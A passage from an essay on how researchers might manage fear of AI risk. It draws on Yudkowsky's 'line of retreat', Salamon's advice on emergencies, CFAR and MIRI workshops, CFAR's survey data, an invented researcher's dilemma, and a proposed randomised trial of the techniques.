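Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI in 2019, thought CFAR's workshops were OK and that much of the material had a very good version. But he had learned that version by talking to Salamon and some of her colleagues, not at the workshop he attended. His experience is a reason to doubt that the lessons can be taught widely, since a technique that works only when its inventor explains it in person won't reach thousands of machine learning researchers.

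### Planning a retreat before looking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published the best-known of these techniques in February 2008. In *Leave a Line of Retreat*, he borrows Sun Tzu's advice to always leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Yudkowsky thinks people should also leave themselves one when they face a frightening idea.

Most people who meet a frightening idea immediately look for reasons it can't be true. Yudkowsky advises them to first admit which idea scares them, then suppose it is true and picture in detail what the world would be like and what they would do. They should weigh the evidence only after that. He hopes that imagining an uncomfortable possibility takes less courage than judging how likely it is, and that imagining it first makes the judging easier.

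His example is an employee who has heard that layoffs are coming next month. Losing the job seems worst while they can't bear to think about it. Once they have worked out how long their savings would last, checked the local job market and decided what to do next, they can estimate their chances of keeping the job more fairly, even though this planning doesn't change those chances.

A reader in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat* objected that asking someone to visualise an alternative reality isn't a good argument, and works only temporarily on people who never had reasons for their belief. This is true, but Yudkowsky doesn't offer the exercise as an argument. Someone who has pictured a world without God still has to decide whether God exists. A more serious worry is that picturing something in detail may make it feel more likely. A researcher who spends an evening imagining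 the arrival of superintelligence could end up less frightened but also judge its likelihood less accurately.

Visualising a feared world can cause dread, which is itself a harm. Rosehadshar and Ben Pace, for example, had bad months even though nothing had yet gone wrong. This counts against Yudkowsky's further claim that visualising such a world does no harm, whether or not that world is real.

The technique also suits fear of a layoff better than fear of extinction. Yudkowsky reassures readers that people get over things, noting that people who have recently become quadriplegic are less sad after six months than they expected to be. But nobody can adjust to a catastrophe that kills everyone. A researcher can plan only for the years before it and for futures in which it doesn't happen, which is still useful if they mostly fear giving up their present life for the cause.

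A line of retreat seems to have helped Yudkowsky himself. By his own account, in 2001 he hadn't yet admitted that his 1997 ideas about AI were mistaken, but he had added work on making AI friendly as a contingency plan. This let him move towards the new work without first declaring the old work wrong. The same approach might suit a veteran like Bengio, whose pain came partly from what he had already built. Such a person could start on alignment as a precaution and judge their career later.

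### A researcher who might have to move

An invented case shows how the methods fit together. Lena is a computer vision researcher in Toronto, and her partner, Sam, looks after his father and can't leave the city. Lena suspects that transformative AI could arrive within about five years, but whenever she tries to work out how likely this is, she finds something else to do. She believes that if it will arrive that soon, she will have to move to San Francisco to work on alignment, and the relationship will end.

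Lena first asks what would be bad about knowing the answer, as Salamon learned to do. She writes, "I'd have to leave Sam." That sentence combines several questions, which she can separate.

| Question | How Lena could find out |
|---|---|
| How likely is transformative AI within five years? | Read forecasts and the evidence behind them |
| If it is likely, could her work reduce the danger? | Try a small problem and show the result to alignment researchers |
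| Would that work have to be in San Francisco? | Ask about remote jobs and research groups in Toronto |
| If so, would she go? | Talk to Sam |

Suppose she guesses a 50% chance of short timelines. If they are short, she gives herself a 40% chance of being useful, and if she is useful, a 25% chance that the work would have to be in San Francisco. Her chance of facing the choice she dreads is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. She had been acting as though short timelines would make that choice certain. And if she did face it, she could still decide to stay.

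She then promises herself and Sam that she won't decide anything about moving for three months, whatever she concludes about timelines. She has to mean it, because if she resigns the week after reading an alarming forecast, neither of them will believe the next promise, and the technique will stop working.

Next, Lena plans her retreat. For half an hour she assumes that transformative AI is five years away and writes down what she would do next Monday. She would ask her manager for one day a week to work on a related problem, and email two people at a local university. Her savings would cover six months without pay. She also pictures the outcome she fears most, in which a laboratory in San Francisco offers her an ideal job. She might turn it down, or take it and spend every other month in Toronto. She likes neither option, but both are easier to bear than the vague disaster she had been avoiding.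 Then she reads the forecasts.

The exercise could still end badly for the relationship. Lena may discover that timelines are short, that she would be very useful, and that only the job in San Francisco would work. Then the conflict she feared is real, and it would be wrong to tell her it was a bucket error. The method's advantage is that she would learn this by answering the questions, and Sam would have known about it for months.

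Lena could also misuse the method. One reader of Salamon's later writing on emergencies admitted to finding emergencies attractive, because in a fire every move is forced and nobody has to take responsibility for difficult choices. If Lena already half wanted to leave Sam, the approach of superintelligence would give her a reason that sounds much nobler than boredom. Separating the questions should help her notice this too, if she answers the last one honestly.

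### What an emergency should change

People who come to believe that AI timelines are short may still not know how much of their lives to rearrange. Salamon addressed this problem in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), after various people told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI.

Her advice depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Somebody with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to skip a night's sleep, but somebody with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. Other ways of gaining something now at the expense of the future, such as running up debts or neglecting exercise, cause problems after different lengths of time.

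Whether overwork helps in an emergency depends on how long the emergency lasts. Suppose, hypothetically, that overwork raises a researcher's monthly output by 30% for six months, after which exhaustion halves it. The sprint gains 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 months of normal work. The researcher then loses half a month's work every month, which cancels the gain after another 3.6 months. The sprint raises total output only if the work stops mattering, or the researcher recovers, within 9.6 months of the start, and a five-year timeline is much longer than that.

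A sacrifice should achieve something, so whether it makes sense depends on what people know about the problem. Salamon gives the example of a homeowner who will lose their house unless they pay the mortgage. Working long hours at a mind-numbing job makes sense for them because they know exactly what the money will do. Someone facing a danger that nobody knows how to prevent can't tell which of their abilities will be useful, so they should be slow to sacrifice general ones such as curiosity, health and friendship.

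Salamon wrote that the period of greatest risk from AI might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody knew well how to create safety. Her advice depended more on this lack of knowledge than on the timing. She thought many people who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as much, even over five years, if they built up general abilities instead. Her examples of wasted effort included people working themselves to exhaustion in more or less random machine learning internships because of AI risk.

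Four years later, the advice that follows from her principles depends more on the type of work. If Shlegeris is right that researchers know of about 40 useful safety measures, somebody installing one of them at an AI company before a release knows fairly well what to do and has a deadline, so a few hard weeks may be worth it. Somebody looking for a way to align a superintelligence doesn't know what steps to take, and needs the rest and curiosity that overwork destroys.

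Salamon adds that an emergency can improve a person's life by acting as a wake-up call, as it did for a friend of hers with cancer who suddenly saw what mattered. She suggests telling this apart from panic by looking at what people do afterwards. After a wake-up call, people exercise, make friends and face minor conflicts they used to avoid. People who are panicking rely on stimulants, live in unpleasant houses and say they have no time to read a textbook.

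This test is useful because a friend can apply it without knowing anything about AI. It also partly answers the worry that comfort will dull justified alarm. Lena could become calmer because she has a plan or because she has stopped thinking about the problem. A friend can't tell which from her mood, but might be able to from her diary. If she has spent every Friday on an alignment problem for three months, her calm hasn't made her complacent.

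Salamon also opposes setting aside romantic plans or plans for children because of AI. She suspects that people who set aside their deepest personal goals damage their ability to care about anything. She bases this on her own experience and on watching others, and says it is probably her hardest opinion to justify. Her view gives Lena a reason to see Sam as more than a drawback for her research, but it doesn't settle what Lena should do if she can't have both.

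### Engage, go home, repeat

Salamon and her colleagues used several of these ideas in the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which CFAR ran with MIRI. Participants learned some technical material. They practised thinking through whether AI was dangerous and how they would try to align a superintelligence, and discussed how to keep the size of the stakes from overwhelming their good sense.

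Many people thought hard about AI risk at a workshop for a few days, returned to their ordinary job or university for some months while the ideas settled, and then came to another workshop. Salamon called this slow acculturation. The gaps let people see whether they still enjoy their friends and care about their work. The gaps also make it easy to leave, because a person who goes home after four days hasn't given anything up.

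Letting people leave easily makes the results harder to judge, however. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop and it does 20 of them some harm. Half of the other 80 come back for a second workshop, but only five of the 20 do. The second workshop then has 45 participants, five of whom were harmed by the first. Teachers who looked only at these participants would put the first workshop's rate of harm at 11%, when it was actually 20%.

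According to Salamon, MIRI hired a sizeable number of people these workshops had helped educate. She disliked describing the programme as outreach or a way to change people's careers, and said its main purpose was to help people orient themselves to the subject. But the two purposes overlapped in staffing, since Shlegeris handled participant intake and taught at the workshops, and also did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs.

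Participants who hope for a job have a reason to hide their distress from a teacher who may interview them. The teacher also has a conflict of interest. If Lena decided at one of these workshops to stay in Toronto and keep her job, that might be an excellent result for her but a disappointing one for MIRI, which was based in Berkeley. The teachers may have handled this well, but an organisation that wants to show that a tool makes thinking safer should have it taught by someone who isn't recruiting.

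As one safeguard against fooling itself, CFAR kept running general workshops that weren't about AI, although people in effective altruism often asked why. Salamon replied that spreading an unusual set of mental tools was "tricky and scary", and that she wanted to try them on a variety of thoughtful people who would say when something seemed like a terrible idea. Someone who has come to learn about planning has less reason than a would-be alignment researcher to pretend that an exercise helped.

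### What CFAR measured

The general workshops also produced the most detailed evidence. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys of CFAR compared the survey answers people gave about a week before a four-day workshop with those they gave roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 (69%) completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

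Keys reported each change in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differed from one another before the workshop. An increase of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

| What the survey measured | Change, in standard deviations | New rank of an average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | 67th percentile |
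| Emotions helping with goals, not hindering | 0.41 | 66th |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | 64th |
| Happiness | 0.19 | 58th |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | 55th |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) | 52nd |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) | 46th |

Emotional stability is probably the closest of these to what a person needs when thinking about Singularity scenarios, and it rose only slightly. Keys trusts the two largest changes least. The workshop teaches people to plan for obstacles and to use their emotions, so participants may simply have learned which answers sound good.

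The survey found no sign that people reasoned better. One puzzle asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, given that Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who isn't. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but people have to consider both possibilities to see it. Before the workshop 34% got it right, compared with 43% of a different group tested afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Tests of three other biases were no more informative, because the sample as a whole didn't clearly show those biases.

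This matters for the objection that the tools weaken people's defenses against false claims. Planning a line of retreat makes any frightening claim easier to consider, including a false one from a cult leader. The training might offset this if it also made people better at rejecting false claims, but Keys's study gives no reason to think that it does.

The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. Keys instead checked whether something else could explain the improvements. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, but participants' scores rose by 0.24. People who answered after 15 months hadn't improved more than those who answered after six, though they would have if participants had been improving steadily anyway.

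He had less evidence on whether people tend to sign up at a low point in their lives and then recover naturally. He emailed CFAR's staff, and the five who replied guessed, on average, that participants arrive at a very slightly high point. Two of them thought participants arrive at a relatively low point, and all five stressed how unsure they were.

Keys also considered the possibility that the 61 people who never completed the second survey hadn't changed at all, which would make the true effects 69% of those he reported. He thought this assumption was too pessimistic, partly because the results stayed the same when CFAR raised the response rate for two workshops to 88% by following up with participants.

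That is reassuring about the average, but it is little evidence against rare harm. If 95% of participants became more emotionally stable by 0.2 standard deviations and 5% became less stable by 1.2, the average would be 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.13, which is what Keys found. People harmed that badly might also refuse to fill in another CFAR survey. An evaluation of a tool for thinking about human extinction should include a count of the people it hurt as well as an average.

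A randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 found improvements in participants' emotional stability and in their confidence that they could solve problems. But Keys warned that the trial had few participants and measured many outcomes, so some results could have been due to chance. A member of the control group later complained online that CFAR had never reported the data. Keys replied that CFAR had thought the data too uninformative to write up, and that this had been a mistake.

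Neither study included questions about AI or measured anyone's research. The only result relevant to Lena's problem is that 67% of participants were in a romantic relationship a year after the workshop, up from 58% before it. At least on average, learning CFAR's techniques didn't make people less likely to have a partner.

### CFAR's return

CFAR later stopped running these workshops for some years. *New CFAR workshop pilot program* (Kingsley, 2025) describes how it started again, almost by accident, in June 2025. Davis Kingsley offered to teach a few classes at a summer camp, other instructors joined in, and the classes grew into a short workshop. CFAR had held experimental workshops in Prague in 2022, but this was its first such event in a while, and Kingsley recalls that it made the staff keen to do more.

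Two full workshops followed in late 2025 and early 2026. CFAR then announced a third in the San Francisco Bay Area, from 30 September to 4 October 2026, where it planned to combine new material with classes from the old curriculum. One old class, goal factoring, would suit Lena. She would list everything she hopes to gain by moving to San Francisco, such as better colleagues and more computing power, then look for other ways to get each of them. Another, the inner simulator, teaches people to imagine that a plan has failed and notice whether they feel surprised.

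These are general workshops, so they can't show whether the AI risk programme worked, but they could provide better evidence than Keys had. The first participants are now reaching the point at which he sent his second survey. If CFAR has more applicants than places, it could choose among equally suitable people by lottery and survey those who miss out, without turning anyone away for the sake of research.

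### Ordinary help

A frightened researcher could also see a therapist. Roberts (2017) combined 207 studies that tracked personality traits during treatment or training. Traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed the most, and the improvements persisted in studies that followed people after treatment ended.

The figure is nearly three times the 0.13 that Keys found for emotional stability, but the groups aren't comparable. Many people in those studies were patients, and those with anxiety disorders, who had the most to gain, changed the most. CFAR's participants attended a four-day workshop rather than months of treatment. The kind of therapy made little difference to how much people changed. If that also holds for fear of AI, a sympathetic person who meets Lena every week may help her as much as any technique designed for Singularity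 scenarios.

A therapist with no background in AI has the advantage of not wanting to recruit Lena, but may treat her belief about AI risk as a symptom. If she says that AI could kill everyone within ten years, a therapist who finds this absurd might spend the sessions on why she thinks so. Sotala's experience suggests that this can be the right question, but for a researcher with good evidence it would be another way to avoid thinking about the risk.

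Friends and colleagues can be a simpler safeguard. The person who told Salamon about the damage done by taking Peter Singer seriously suggested that staff at organisations concerned with AI risk may cope better partly because somebody notices when they start to spiral. CFAR also tried to create such ties. One staff member estimated that helping people get to know each other was 90% of the reason for its alumni reunions and 15% of the reason for its AI risk workshops. Alumni who say a workshop helped them may therefore be describing the effect of the friends they made there.

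Having a concrete research problem may help as much as any of these methods. Aaronson asked for one, and Gates's more interested participants said they lacked one. It also gives people a way to act, and Bengio says acting relieved his anxiety.

| Method | Main evidence | Comparison group? | Measured research output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of retreat | Yudkowsky's reasoning and his own use of it | No | No |
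| Separating questions | Salamon's examples; most CFAR alumni say the idea rings true | No | No |
| Emergency principles | Salamon's observations | No | No |
| Repeated AI risk workshops | Organisers' accounts; some participants joined MIRI | No | No, only hiring |
| General CFAR workshop, 2012 | Small trial, never fully reported at the time | Yes, randomised | No |
| General CFAR workshops, 2014–15 | Keys's surveys | No | No |
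| Therapy and similar help | Roberts's 207 studies, none chosen for fear of AI | In some studies | No |

### A trial of the tools

A fair trial would need participants who avoid the subject. To find them, the organisers could adapt the reading experiment proposed earlier by offering each researcher both the hopeful text and the frightening one. Those who paid more to avoid the frightening text than the hopeful one would be eligible. If a tenth of the people invited responded and a fifth of those qualified, the organisers would need to invite 20,000 people to find 400 participants.

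The organisers would then randomly assign the 400 to four equal groups. Everyone would spend the same number of hours with a counsellor and with an alignment researcher, but what they did in those hours would depend on their group.

| | Ordinary counselling about stress | Separating questions and planning a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| General talk about research | 100 people | 100 people |
| A small alignment problem in their own specialism | 100 people | 100 people |

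Comparing the columns shows what the tools add to ordinary counselling, and comparing the rows shows what a concrete problem adds, with 200 people on each side of both comparisons. Some people would get over their fears without help, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups, so they wouldn't make one method look better than another.

The counsellors should work from a written manual and have no connection with any organisation that hires alignment researchers. Using a manual would test whether people other than Salamon and her colleagues can teach the techniques. Before they start, the organisers should also publish the outcomes they plan to measure and how they will analyse them, so that they can't later report only the most favourable results.

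After two weeks, the researchers would offer every participant a free paper on AI risk and record who read it. After a year, they would pay each participant to spend two days writing a proposal for alignment research. Experts who didn't know each participant's group would score the proposals, and anyone who declined to write one would get zero. Scoring only the people who had moved into alignment would be misleading, because a tool that brought in many moderately good researchers could lower the average score while adding much useful work.

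With 200 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who had started some alignment work. It would be much worse at detecting harm, because if the tools raised the rate of serious breakdowns from 2% to 5%, the organisers would need nearly 600 people in each group for the same chance of detecting it. Even if none of the 200 people who learned the tools had a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The organisers would therefore have to follow up everybody who dropped out, ask participants' friends how they were doing, and check again after two years for regret.

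Studies of these tools should also record how worried participants are. If the tools left people calmer but less likely than the comparison group to do any alignment work, they would have reduced worry that was useful.

To test whether the tools disable useful protections, the organisers could show everyone two equally convincing, alarming claims about AI, one well supported and one that experts had found baseless. People who had learned to consider frightening ideas more fairly should become more willing to accept the well-supported claim but not the baseless one. If they came to believe both, the tools would have made them easier to frighten with baseless claims, even if more of them had also taken up alignment research.
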